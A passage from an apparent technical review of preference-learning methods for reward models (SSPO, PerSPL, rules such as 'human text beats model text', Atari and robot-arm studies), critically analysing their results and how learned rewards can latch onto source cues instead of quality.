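One of the main experiments used 611 pairs. With unit variances, a 5% chance of failure and a threshold at distance t from each mean, the condition becomes 1,222 · exp(−t²/2) ≤ 0.05. So t must be at least 4.5, and the two means must lie about nine standard deviations apart. The bound is somewhat loose, but even for exactly normal scores the gap would have to be about eight standard deviations.

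Real preference scores overlap far more than that. With the means two standard deviations apart, as in the earlier example, the chance that one threshold separates all 611 pairs is effectively zero. The condition also gets harder to meet with more data, since 6,113 pairs would need a gap of about ten standard deviations. Lee and colleagues present the theorem as a conceptual foundation for cases where the model already distinguishes responses by a wide margin, but such a model would hardly need more labels.

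SSPO doesn't depend on perfect separation, because a least-error threshold exists however much the scores overlap. The more serious limitation is that the theorem covers only the labelled responses, not the unlabelled pool, where the prompts are different and the responses may come from another source. If all the scores in the pool are two points higher, a threshold that was perfect on the labelled pairs can mark nearly every response as a winner.

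### Results with 611 comparisons

In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues kept 1% or 10% of UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 comparisons labelled by an AI judge. They took the unpaired responses from UltraChat, a collection of chat conversations. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model, and measured its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | 1% of labels | 10% of labels |
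|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 13.2 | 18.1 |
| SSRM | 14.9 | 16.2 |
| DPO | 17.0 | 18.0 |
| SPA | 18.2 | 19.1 |
| SimPO, plus imitation of UltraChat | 25.1 | 27.3 |
| DPO, plus imitation of UltraChat | 26.5 | 29.5 |
| SSPO | 26.7 | 30.0 |

SPA has the model write new answers and label them itself. With 611 comparisons, SSPO beat SPA by 8.5 points. With the same 611, it also beat every method that had ten times as many labels but did not train on imitating UltraChat. With all the UltraFeedback labels, SSPO still led SPA by 32.4% to 26.2%.

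The table has no row for the model before training, but *SimPO* reports 17.1% for the same Mistral model. DPO with 611 pairs therefore did not improve the model, and SSRM and SimPO apparently made it worse. These weak baselines make SSPO's lead look larger, though its 26.7% is still a real improvement on 17.1%.

The results for Llama3-8B-Instruct are harder to interpret. SSPO scored 14.8% with 1% of the labels, just behind SSRM's 14.9%, and 20.7% with 10%. *SimPO* reports 26.0% for the model without further training, which is higher than any method's score on Llama in Lee and colleagues' main comparison. Either every method made the model worse or the two groups ran it differently, so the Llama scores are useful only for comparing the methods with one another.

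### Labels or exposure to good text

Unlike ordinary DPO, SSPO uses pseudo-labels and has 20,786 more responses to learn from. Training a model to imitate good answers can improve it without any preference labels, so the comparison with DPO can't show whether the pseudo-labels or the extra responses helped.

The table's imitation rows separate them. In these rows, Lee and colleagues combined a standard preference loss on the labelled pairs with plain imitation of the same UltraChat text, treating every response as good. With 1% of the labels, this raised DPO from 17.0% to 26.5%. SSPO scored 0.2 points higher, a difference of fewer than two of the benchmark's 805 questions. SimPO with imitation is a closer control because SSPO uses SimPO's loss on the pairs. With 1% of the labels, imitation accounts for 11.9 of the 13.5 points between SimPO and SSPO, which leaves 1.6 for everything else. With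 10% of the labels, 2.7 points remain.

Lee and colleagues conclude that SSPO's labels identify better responses, whereas imitation reinforces all responses equally. The results are compatible with a small effect of that kind. But SSPO had its own tuned learning rate and decay rate, while the two imitation runs used a fixed weight of 1 for the imitation loss. That difference could account for a point or two.

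The similar scores make sense because a winning label, like imitation, raises the average log-probability of the response. The two differ only in how strongly they weight each response. If most UltraChat responses scored above the threshold, SSPO would amount to a weighted form of imitation. Only losing labels train the model in a way that imitation doesn't, by making it less likely to write a response.

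The case study has the same ambiguity. Lee and colleagues looked for benchmark questions that resembled something in UltraChat but nothing in the labelled pairs. One was how to sew a button on a shirt. UltraChat had an answer to nearly the same question, with a list of materials, numbered steps and tips, and SSPO had labelled it as winning. After training, the SSPO model answered the benchmark question with numbered steps. A model trained with KTO on only the UltraFeedback data gave two vague sentences. In their conference slides, Lee and colleagues attributed the better format to exposure to UltraChat. Plain imitation of UltraChat's answers would provide the same exposure, and the comparison with KTO can't rule out imitation as the explanation.

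A toy experiment raises a further doubt about where the accuracy comes from. Each prompt was a list of ten random words, and the shortest word counted as better than the longest. Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 1,000 unpaired responses and 10, 50 or 100 labelled pairs. With correct labels, SSPO's accuracy was 84%, 88% and 96% respectively, while DPO's was 74%, 78% and 85%. They then swapped the winner and loser in half of the pairs.

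| Method, half the labels swapped | 10 pairs | 50 pairs | 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57.1 | 56.7 | 55.4 |
| SimPO | 59.4 | 56.3 | 53.4 |
| SSPO | 75.7 | 65.6 | 56.3 |

Labels that are wrong half the time carry no information about the preference, so SSPO's 75.7% must have another source, although Lee and colleagues describe the result as robustness to noise. The figure falls as more of these labels are added. GPT-2 may already have slightly favoured short words, as SimPO's 59.4% suggests, and the pseudo-labels may have strengthened that tendency. The tendency happened to be right for this task, but the same process would strengthen a wrong one just as readily.

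### Scores from different prompts

Labelling by a threshold assumes that a given score means the same thing for every prompt, but pairwise training does not ensure this, as Xu and colleagues point out in their work on PerSPL. The Bradley–Terry rule uses only the difference between two scores, so adding a constant c(x) to every score for prompt x does not change the predicted preferences, and training does not determine c(x).

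They illustrate this with two prompts. On the first, the preferred response scores 101 and the rejected one 100. On the second, the scores are 1 and 0. The model ranks both pairs correctly, so its ordinary accuracy is 100%. But a threshold of 50 would label both responses to the first prompt as winning and both to the second as losing, so half the labels would be wrong. Even the best threshold mislabels one of the four responses.

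To measure this, Xu and colleagues compare preferred and rejected responses across prompts as well as within them. The example gives four comparisons:

- 101 against 100, which is right
- 101 against 0, which is right
- 1 against 0, which is right
- 1 against 100, which is wrong

So the cross-prompt accuracy is 75%. Subtracting each pair's mean score gives both pairs scores of 0.5 and −0.5, so a threshold of 0 labels all four responses correctly.

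SSPO's score can't shift in quite this way because it is tied to the model's actual probabilities, but its level still varies with the prompt. If a prompt asks for a sentence to be repeated word for word, almost every token is predictable, and an answer with an average token probability of 0.9 scores about −1. A good short story with an average of 0.4 scores about −9. A single threshold for both would separate answers by predictability as well as quality. Xu and colleagues didn't run SSPO, because it learns one set of preferences for everybody and PerSPL learns a separate set for each user. The size of this effect in SSPO is therefore unknown.

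### Centring the scores

Subtracting the pair's mean is impossible for a single response, because it has no pair. The model has to learn scores that are already centred. Xu and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the labelled pairs:

L_centre = average of [(r⁺ + r⁻) / 2]²

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. With PerSPL's weight of 0.01, the pair (101, 100) incurs a penalty of about 101, while its Bradley–Terry loss is only 0.31. Training brings both scores down together until they lie on either side of zero. The hope is that the model then also gives centred scores to responses it meets alone.

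The penalty is older than PerSPL. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used it in *Helping or Herding?* to combine several reward models, because the median or minimum of their scores is meaningless if each model has its own constant for each prompt. They point out that reward models trained on ratings of single items, such as toxicity ratings, don't have this problem. The *TRL documentation*, for Hugging Face's popular library for training language models, lists the penalty as an option that is off by default.

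Xu and colleagues also prove a bound that explains why centring should help. The expected logistic loss on cross-prompt comparisons exceeds the loss on ordinary pairs by at most a quarter of the variance of the pairs' mean scores. If every pair has the same mean score, the two kinds of comparison are about equally hard. Unlike SSPO's theorem, this bound doesn't require winners and losers to be far apart, but it too covers only labelled pairs, not the unlabelled pool.

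Centring also assumes that average response quality is the same for every prompt. If a prompt has two excellent responses, the slightly worse one still ends up below zero. A losing label therefore means that a response is worse than the usual alternative for its prompt, though it may still be good. This is harmless if the model only ranks responses to the same prompt, but it would cause errors if the model had to judge whether a response was good enough to send.

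### How PerSPL labels responses for each user

PerSPL trains a reward model whose scores depend on the user as well as the prompt and response. Each user has judged only a few pairs (9 to 150 in the main experiments), but all users share a pool of thousands of responses with no labels or user names. Most of the model stays fixed. It takes its features from an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters and learns only a small set of scoring directions and each user's weights for combining them.

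1. The model first trains on the labelled pairs alone, with the centring penalty.
2. For each user, the program fits a curve from score to the probability that a response with that score was the preferred one. The curve can take any shape as long as it never falls as the score rises.
3. It scores responses from the pool for that user. If the curve gives a probability above a confidence threshold τ, the response is labelled as winning, and if it gives one below 1 − τ, as losing. The program skips the rest.
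4. A freshly initialised model trains on the labelled pairs and the pseudo-labels together, again with the penalty. The labelled pairs get 60% to 80% of the weight.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat with the new model.

The same response can win for a user who likes detail and lose for one who likes brevity. Every labelled pair adds one winner and one loser to the data behind the curve, so SSPO's prior of 0.5 is built in. A new user with nine judged pairs provides only 18 scores for fitting the curve and estimating when the model's confidence reaches 90%.

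PerSPL had the highest average accuracy of the eight methods that Xu and colleagues compared on four benchmarks. On Chatbot Arena, where real users had compared chatbot answers, it reached 83.0% for users in the training data and 81.0% for new users. The best competitor, LoRe, which uses the same kind of scoring model without the pool, reached 81.3% and 78.4%.

### Unpaired data with and without centring

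Xu and colleagues tested centring and unpaired data separately and together on two benchmarks. One, HelpSteer2, has simulated users who give different weights to human ratings of qualities such as correctness and verbosity. The other has real users' choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The figures are accuracies on held-out comparisons from seen users (those in the training data).

| Training | HelpSteer2, milder differences between users | HelpSteer2, sharper differences | Reddit, 100 labels per user | Reddit, 150 labels per user |
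|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 70.9 | 65.4 | 69.5 | 69.0 |
| Labels and centring | 70.9 | 65.5 | 69.4 | 69.1 |
| Labels and unpaired data | 66.5 | 62.5 | 63.7 | 62.5 |
| Labels, unpaired data and centring | 71.6 | 66.0 | 70.7 | 70.9 |

Unpaired data lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points without centring and raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with centring. Centring by itself changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points, as expected, because shifting both scores in a pair by the same amount doesn't affect which is higher. For the same reason, a reward model can pass the usual accuracy test and still be useless for labelling single responses.

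The benefit was smaller for new users. With centring, unpaired data changed their accuracy by between 0.0 and 0.6 points, and the 95% interval excluded zero in only one of the four settings. Without centring, it lowered their accuracy by 1.1 to 7.1 points, so the harm was again larger than the benefit. Centring in PerSPL therefore mainly prevented unpaired data from lowering accuracy.

Centring may not work by making the pseudo-labels more accurate. In a separate check on models trained only on labelled pairs, Xu and colleagues examined the most confident tenth of the candidate labels. Centring raised the share that were correct by 2.2 points on HelpSteer2. On Reddit, where centring had made the most difference to training, the share fell by 1.2 points, which is within the margin of error of 3.7.

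The confidence threshold mattered surprisingly little in PerSPL. On HelpSteer2 with sharper differences, thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 gave accuracies within 0.3 points of one another, even though a threshold of 0.5 excludes almost nothing. In SURF, by contrast, lowering the threshold from 0.97 to 0.95 hurt performance. PerSPL may be less sensitive because its trainable part is too small to memorise many false labels, but Xu and colleagues didn't test a larger one.

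Another experiment on the same benchmark compared PerSPL with MRM, the strongest competitor there, with labels flipped at random. PerSPL's lead grew to 5.1 points with 40% of the labels flipped and to 6.7 with 50%. At 50% the labels are random, as in SSPO's toy experiment, so the lead there can't come from learning what each user prefers. It more likely comes from the fixed features, which already reflect a general idea of a good answer.

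### When other models wrote the unlabelled responses

Unlabelled text often comes from a different source than the labelled pairs. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of this difference on PersonalLLM, a benchmark of model-written answers with simulated users. Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, wrote the answers in the labelled pairs. The researchers gradually replaced these models' answers in the unlabelled pool with answers from two others, Command R+ and GPT-4 Turbo. They flipped a fifth of the labels throughout, because PerSPL scores above 95% on this benchmark with clean labels, which leaves almost no room for improvement. With the flipped labels, the model scored 81.5% when trained on the labelled pairs alone.

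| Share of the pool from the two other models | Overall gain from the pool | Gain for seen users | Gain for new users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.21 | 4.25 | 2.17 |
| 25% | 3.07 | 4.13 | 2.00 |
| 50% | 2.14 | 3.24 | 1.05 |
| 75% | 1.22 | 2.27 | 0.17 |
| 100% | 0.66 | 1.54 | −0.21 |

The overall gain shrank by about four fifths but stayed above zero, with a 95% interval of 0.10 to 1.18 points in the last row. Xu and colleagues conclude that the benefit persists even when the whole pool comes from unfamiliar models. It does not persist for new users, whose results in that case were slightly worse than with no pool.

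This shift was mild. The two substitute chatbots were of the same generation as the other six and answered the same kinds of prompt, and Xu and colleagues warn that the result doesn't extend to arbitrary changes in topic or population. The shift in SSPO's main experiment was larger, because its threshold came from UltraFeedback and its unpaired responses from UltraChat, which differ in both their prompts and the sources of their answers.

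## Comparisons labelled by the source of the text

For SSPO and PerSPL, a difference in origin between labelled and unlabelled text was a source of error. Other methods use the origin as the label. In these assumption-based comparisons, a pair of items, A and B, gets the label

y = g(s(A), s(B))

Here s(A) is the source of A, such as a person, a particular model or one stage of a model's training. The function g is a fixed rule that assigns a win, a loss or a tie to each pair of sources. Replacing A with any other text from the same source leaves the label unchanged.

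Whether a model can learn anything useful from such labels depends on three things:

- How often the rule is right. Researchers can estimate this by showing judges a sample of the pairs.
- Whether its errors are systematic. They almost always are, because the rule errs in one direction. If the rule is that human text wins, every wrong label puts a worse human text above a better machine text, and none does the opposite. Any habit that is more common in human writing, good or bad, then appears more often among the winners.
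- Whether a model can satisfy the rule by recognising the source instead of the quality. This can happen even if the rule is right for every pair, since a model that can tell human text from machine text will fit all the labels without knowing what makes a text good.

### Zhou and Xu's three rules

Kaufmann and colleagues' example of labels made from assumptions is Zhou and Xu's *Learning to Compare for Better Training and Evaluation* (2020). Zhou and Xu wanted to evaluate programs that write stories and conversational replies automatically. Researchers often scored such text by the phrases it shared with a human-written reference, which works badly in conversation because two good replies may have no phrase in common. Zhou and Xu instead trained BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to compare two texts written for the same context and classify the first as better than, worse than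 or indistinguishable from the second.

They labelled its training pairs with three rules:

1. Human text beats model text.
2. Two texts from the same source tie. Either people wrote both, or both came from the same checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training.
3. Text from a later checkpoint beats text from an earlier checkpoint of the same model.

Under the human-over-model and same-source rules, Zhou and Xu count n(2n − 1) comparisons from n human texts and n machine texts. With 1,000 of each, that would be almost two million comparisons, about half of them ties. This count includes every possible pair, but their method requires both texts in a pair to have the same context, which leaves far fewer.

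The checkpoint rule labels text from the later checkpoint as better because a model's writing tends to improve until training converges. But progress is uneven, and a model can get worse late in training as it overfits. Zhou and Xu therefore required a gap of at least 10% of the total training between two checkpoints and never paired two that had almost converged. In a run of 100,000 steps, step 20,000 could be paired with step 30,000 but not with step 25,000. Steps 85,000 and 100,000 are far enough apart, but they would not be paired if the model had almost converged by step 85,000.

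They also trained the evaluator on a curriculum, starting with checkpoints that were far apart, where the difference in quality should be easy to see, and moving to gradually narrower gaps.

The rule that two texts from the same source are tied holds only on average. Zhou and Xu took both machine texts from one checkpoint so that their expected quality would be similar, but a model can answer the same message well one time and badly the next, and the rule still labels the pair a tie. They did not measure how often any of the rules was right. People in their study rated only machine-written texts, so the ratings can't show how often human text was better.

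### Human ratings and the ablation

Zhou and Xu tested the evaluator against scores from twenty graduate students, who rated 2,000 machine-written texts from 1 to 5, with one student per text. The students also rated another 40 texts, half by direct scoring and half by comparing each with four others. The students' agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.53 for scores and 0.76 for comparisons. The ratings of these 40 texts were the only human labels used to train the evaluator.

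To rank text generators, the program repeatedly picked two of them, compared their responses to the same input and updated a skill rating for each, much as in chess. Zhou and Xu then calculated the Spearman correlation between these ratings and the generators' average human scores. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. For DailyDialog, a collection of 13,000 everyday conversations, they repeated the test with parts of the method removed:

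| Version of the evaluator | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.764 |
| Without the checkpoint rule | 0.728 |
| Without the human-over-model and same-source rules | 0.697 |
| Without BERT's earlier training | 0.644 |
| Without human labels | 0.602 |
| Without ties | 0.557 |
| Classifier that calls single texts human or machine | 0.491 |

The three rules alone gave 0.602. The fairest comparison is with the classifier's 0.491, because it also learned without human ratings. ADEM, an earlier evaluator trained on human scores, reached 0.541. Adding human labels then helped more than any of the rules, although the labels covered only about 40 texts. The same 20 students supplied the test scores, so part of that gain may come from learning how these students rate.

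Removing ties hurt performance even more than removing the human labels. Zhou and Xu think ties help because the evaluator doesn't have to choose when it is unsure, and because texts from the same model are usually similar in quality. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) also found ties crucial when training a critic to compare a model's answers with an expert's. As the model's answers approach the expert's in quality, a critic that can't declare a tie can only guess.

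The study is too small to rank the rules by importance. Zhou and Xu don't state how many generators they ranked. They mention both 20 and 100 ratings per generator, so the 2,000 ratings could cover 100 generators or 20. With 20 generators, a standard 95% interval around 0.764 would run from about 0.48 to 0.90 and include every other figure in the table. With 100, it would run from about 0.66 to 0.84, which excludes the figures for the versions without ties or human labels, but not those for the versions without the checkpoint rule or the other two rules. Every version ranked the same generators, so a paired test could detect smaller differences, but Zhou and Xu report none. Such wide intervals are common in this kind of work. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) reports an interval of −0.09 to 0.84 for a popular measure of word overlap.

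The ablation also kept the human labels whenever it removed a rule. Those labels cover machine-written text, so the evaluator may have learned from them some of what it would have learned from the missing rule. No version shows how well one rule works by itself.

Ranking whole generators is also easier than judging single texts, because many comparisons average out the evaluator's mistakes. Preference learning needs correct judgements of single texts. For these, the full method's correlation with human scores was 0.473 for conversation and 0.392 for stories, compared with 0.197 and 0.105 for the human-or-machine classifier. The study therefore suggests that comparisons built from assumptions, with a few human labels, can train a better judge than human-or-machine classification, at least for the text generators of 2020.

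### Satisfying the rule by recognising the source

Suppose judges prefer the human text in 70% of pairs, but the rule labels it the winner in every pair. A predictor that matched the judges' preferences perfectly would agree with only 70% of the labels, while one that detects machine style might agree with 99%. Training rewards agreement with the labels, so it favours the second predictor.

| Predictor | Agreement with the rule | Agreement with judges, human against machine | Agreement with judges, machine against machine |
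|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the judges' preferences | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Spots machine style | 99% | about 70% | about 50% |

As with the "longer wins" rule, held-out pairs with the same kind of label would hide the problem. Even when tested against real judges on pairs of one human and one machine text, the predictor agrees with them a respectable 70% of the time. For comparison, Kaufmann and colleagues cite a project in which screened labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The problem appears when both texts come from machines, because they share the machine style and the predictor has little basis for choosing. The predictor will be used on such pairs, whether to pick the best of a model's answers or to reward the model in training.

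The mathematics leads to the same result. Let h(x) be the probability that a person wrote text x, judging from the text alone, when half of all texts are human. If a Bradley–Terry reward model learns the human-over-model labels as well as possible, its score is

r(x) = log [h(x) / (1 − h(x))]

plus a constant for each prompt. This is the log-odds that a person wrote the text. Quality affects the score only where it is evidence of who the author was.

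The same-source rule strengthens the effect, because training then penalises any preference between two texts from one checkpoint, however much they differ in quality. With independently drawn sources, the ideal probability of a tie is

P(tie) = h(A)h(B) + (1 − h(A))(1 − h(B))

If text A has a 5% chance of being human-written and text B a 1% chance, the ideal evaluator assigns a 94% probability to a tie, 5% to a win for A and 1% to a win for B. It only slightly prefers the text that looks more human.

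That preference can still be useful if machine text is recognizable because it is badly written. Text generators in 2020 often produced dull or incoherent replies, so the less machine-like of two replies may well have been the better one. But even then, seeming less machine-like was not a reliable sign of quality. In *Judge the Judges*, Gârbacea, Carton and colleagues (2019) compared ways of ranking a dozen product-review generators and found that people's evaluations did not correlate well with those of classifiers trained to separate human from machine text.

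*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) used text from newer models to test whether a detector of AI text could judge writing quality. Pangram, a commercial detector, picked the more human-looking text in each pair. It agreed with every label on 1,120 pairs of human and AI writing, but scored 47.3% on 300 pairs in which both texts were human and 48.4% on 1,959 pairs of AI answers, about the same as guessing. The labels favoured the human text in all 1,120 mixed pairs, so Pangram could match them by recognising the source, without being able to judge quality. Text from recent models is still easy to recognise. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), Pangram flagged over 97% of most kinds of AI-written peer reviews.

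The shortcut also exists when both sources are models. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied labels from the rule that a larger model's answer beats a smaller one's. Suppose a feature such as bold text appears in a share p_w of the larger model's answers and a share p_l of the smaller one's. Someone who looks only at this feature, and guesses when it doesn't distinguish the two answers, can predict the label with accuracy

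½ + ½ |p_w − p_l|

If the shares are 80% and 20%, the accuracy is 80%, regardless of which answers are better. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't lower this accuracy.

Several features together can be enough to identify the source almost perfectly. Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the formatting of answers to school mathematics problems, without their length or content. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random winner above a random loser, was 0.83 for one pair of models and 1.00 for another. Language models trained with DPO on data from a single pair of models fitted their labels much better than models trained on an AI judge's labels did, but they did worse on benchmarks. This would be expected if they had learned to recognise the source. Curci and colleagues did not remove the formatting cues and retrain, so they haven't shown that these cues caused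 the poor results. When they drew answers from nine models instead of two, average results improved for three of the four models they trained.

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, compared how well a classifier recognises a text's source with how well it chooses among texts from one source. They trained it to tell answers by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 from those of GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model, using eight features, including length, topic and another model's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. Its AUC was 0.83 on answers written for adults and 0.91 on answers written for children. The classifier then picked the best of 16 answers by GPT-OSS-20B. An AI judge preferred its pick to a random one of the 16 in 58% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie. Wiliński and colleagues point out that the 16 answers were often similar, which would limit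 any judge, so source recognition may not explain the whole drop.

Wiliński and colleagues also used such classifiers as a reward in training, where the shortcut made the trained model worse. The classifiers gave higher scores to longer answers. A small language model that had already learned to imitate the GPT-5.1 answers went from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, although the answers it was meant to resemble averaged 532. By the end of training, the classifiers scored its answers above real GPT-5.1 answers about 92% of the time. But its win rate against the original model, as it was before any of this training, was only 58.1%, down from 79.0% after imitation alone. When the researchers kept retraining the classifiers on the model's latest answers, length stayed near 648 tokens and the win rate rose to 85.8%.

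### What the checkpoint rule adds

Zhou and Xu noticed part of this problem. They noted that the human-over-model and same-source rules always label two machine texts as indistinguishable, although the evaluator's job is to compare texts from two different machines. An evaluator that learned these rules too well would call every such comparison a tie. The checkpoint rule adds pairs of machine texts in which one is labelled better, so the evaluator can't judge those pairs by telling human from machine.

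The same problem affects training. In the companion paper *Self-Adversarial Learning with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation*, Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2020) used a similar evaluator to reward a text generator whenever a new sentence beat its earlier ones. If the evaluator had learned that all machine sentences are equally bad, every comparison would be a tie and the reward would always be zero. So they added pairs in which sentences from late in the generator's initial training counted as real and those from early on counted as fake.

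Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, later arrived at a similar remedy. They had example answers from GPT-4 and wanted a reward model for much smaller language models. They argued that if they labelled GPT-4's answers as winners and the small model's as losers, the reward model might learn GPT-4's verbs and formatting instead of what makes an answer good. So they first trained the small model to imitate GPT-4, then labelled its new answers as winners and its old answers as losers. The winners and losers then came from versions of the same model and shared most of its habits.

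In the test, each reward model picked the best of several answers from the small model. The reward model trained on before-and-after comparisons did better than those trained with GPT-4's answers as winners, and came close to one trained on human preferences. With GPT-4 as the judge, its picks won 42% and lost 23% of comparisons on harmlessness, and won 32% and lost 38% on helpfulness. But GPT-4 had also written the examples, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own.

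Comparing versions of one model makes the source of a text harder to recognise. But early checkpoints may repeat themselves or rely on stock phrases, which an evaluator can learn to associate with undertrained models. This does less harm than learning to recognise machine style in general, because repetition and stock phrases are also faults. Later checkpoints can also acquire habits that are not improvements, and a rule that labels their text as better rewards those habits too.

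One of Zhou and Xu's tests suggests that their evaluator had learned more than to prefer text from later checkpoints. They used it to decide when to stop training a text generator. It compared each new checkpoint with the previous ones, and training stopped after five checkpoints in a row had each lost more comparisons than they won. An evaluator that always preferred later text would never have stopped the training. Theirs chose the stopping point that people rated best in nine of ten runs, while the human-or-machine classifier did so in four. Their evaluator was also trained on human labels, so the rules may not explain all of this result.

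## The assumption that human work beats model work

Zhou and Xu's rule that human text beats model text is cheap to apply. Any collection of good human answers turns into comparisons once a model has answered the same prompts, and recordings of a skilled player can serve the same purpose against an agent's own attempts. But such labels teach a model what judges want only if three premises hold:

- People's work is better than the model's on average.
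- The difference lies in something that judges care about.
- The human work stays better in those respects as the model improves.

If judges would pick the human item in a share q of the pairs, then labels that always prefer the human item have accuracy q. If q is below 0.5, random labels would be more accurate. Even when q is high, a model trained on these labels may learn to recognise the source of an item instead of what judges prefer. q can also fall during training while the labels stay the same.

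### Expert play against an agent's play

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) applied this assumption to nine video games. The agents first learned to imitate recordings of an expert game tester. A program then cut clips of about 1.7 seconds from the agents' play, and an annotator, usually a script with access to the game's score, compared 500 pairs of them. In some runs, the program also paired each of these 1,000 clips with a random clip of the expert and labelled the expert's clip as better. This added 1,000 labels without the annotator, who gave 6,800 over all of training.

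| Game | Expert's average score | Agent's score with automatic labels | Effect of the automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | Helped |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | Helped |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | Helped |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | No clear effect |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | No clear effect |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | No clear effect |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | No clear effect |
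| Pong | −8 | 19 | No clear effect |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | Hurt |

The labels helped in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Hero, where an agent that explores at random rarely makes progress. The expert was far better than the agent in all three, but also in Q\*bert and Seaquest, where the labels had little effect.

In Breakout, good players knock a tunnel through a wall of bricks and send the ball behind it. The expert never did this, and Ibarz and colleagues blame the expert's poor recordings for the harm from the automatic labels. The evidence is weak, because Breakout scores varied widely between the three runs, depending on whether the agent discovered the tunnel. In Enduro and Pong the trained agents also outplayed the expert, yet the labels did no clear damage. This may be because all the automatic labels compared the expert with the early imitator, and none covered the much better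 agent that came later.

The rule may have helped most in games where many of its labels were technically false. Points are rare in Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, so two short clips often contain none. The scripted annotator calls such clips equal, while the rule prefers the expert's. An expert walking toward a key earns nothing for several seconds, and the false label rewards that progress. If this explanation is right, the automatic labels added information about what leads to points, which an annotator who sees only 1.7-second clips can't provide. In Private Eye, the agent did worse with the annotator's comparisons alone than with plain imitation, and adding the automatic labels prevented most of that damage.

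Labels based on the model's own predictions didn't work as well here. Ibarz and colleagues also tried a technique from image classification that trains a model to agree with an averaged copy of itself on unlabelled images. It barely reduced the number of labels needed and made training less stable. They suspect the reward in these games changes too abruptly with the screen image for such methods to work.

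An accident during the experiments shows how easily a small visual difference can reveal whether a clip came from the expert or the agent. At first, the program blanked out the on-screen score slightly differently in the expert's recordings than in the agent's play. That mismatch reduced the agents' scores to zero in the games that depended most on the recordings. Ibarz and colleagues describe this as a weakness of the agent. A reward model trained to rank the expert's clips first could have exploited the same mismatch, because it could have satisfied every automatic label using only the blanked patch.

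Besides the labels, their training included a term that tied the agent to the expert's moves. When they gradually removed this term, scores rose in Enduro, where the agent was better than the expert, and fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where it wasn't. The right time to stop treating human play as the standard therefore depends on when the agent overtakes it, which a developer can't easily tell without access to the true score.

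### Unlabelled attempts that succeeded

The rule can also fail because some of the supposedly worse attempts are good. In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) used about 8,000 recorded episodes for each of four tasks with a simulated robot arm, such as stacking a banana. For their main comparison, they picked each successful episode as a demonstration with a probability of one in sixteen. Several of their methods treated all other episodes as failures, including about fifteen in sixteen of the successes. The classifier learned from rewards of 0 or 1 for single moments and never saw pairs, but these methods still assumed that demonstrations beat everything else.

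A little algebra shows why this need not be fatal. Let s(x) be how often a camera image x occurs in successful episodes and f(x) how often it occurs in failed ones, and let α be the share of the unlabelled pool that comes from successes. Suppose that the demonstrations look just like the other successes and that training gives the demonstrations and the pool equal weight. The ideal classifier then gives the image a reward of

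R(x) = s(x) / [s(x) + α s(x) + (1 − α) f(x)]

An image that occurs only in successes gets a score of 1/(1 + α), which is 0.67 if half the pool succeeded. Correct labels would give it 1. An image that occurs only in failures still gets 0. The false labels therefore narrow the range of scores but keep their order. The same is true of pairs, because the ideal Bradley–Terry score also rises with s(x)/f(x).

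The argument fails if the demonstrations differ from the other successes in some visible way, or if the network memorises them. It would then give low rewards to successful episodes that it doesn't recognise. Konyushkova and colleagues tried several ways to prevent this:

- The crudest method gave every moment of a demonstration a reward of 1 and every other moment 0, and trained the agent on these numbers directly. It worked on one task but did worse than plain imitation on two others.
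- Training a classifier on the same labels, with corrections for hidden successes, did much better than imitation.
- Their own method gave demonstrations a reward of 1 only after a set time, since a robot hasn't solved the task when it starts. It then split the data in two, trained a classifier on each half and used each classifier to relabel the other half. After a few repetitions, a success first marked as a failure could recover its reward.

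With 181 to 371 demonstrations per task, their method was among the best on all four tasks and came close to training with the true reward on several. Imitation reached a third to two thirds of that level. Another test used the simulator's true reward to label each step of 16 to 47 episodes. Agents trained on those episodes alone sometimes did no better than agents trained by imitation. Adding the unlabelled episodes and treating them all as failures, even the successful ones, brought the agents close to the true-reward level.

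These results depended on another 59 to 101 annotated episodes per task, which Konyushkova and colleagues used to choose their settings, and on a training algorithm that keeps the agent close to the recorded actions. A different algorithm learned nothing useful when they gave it a learned reward, although it had reached reasonable scores on two tasks with the true reward.

### Pairs of human and model text

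*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) tested the rule as a way to prepare preference predictors for text. The predictors trained first on a large set of comparisons from public websites, then on a small set for a particular task. Normally, people had written both texts in each website pair, one better and one worse. For this experiment, the researchers trained a language model with about 3 billion parameters to imitate the better Reddit texts, then replaced the worse ones with its output.

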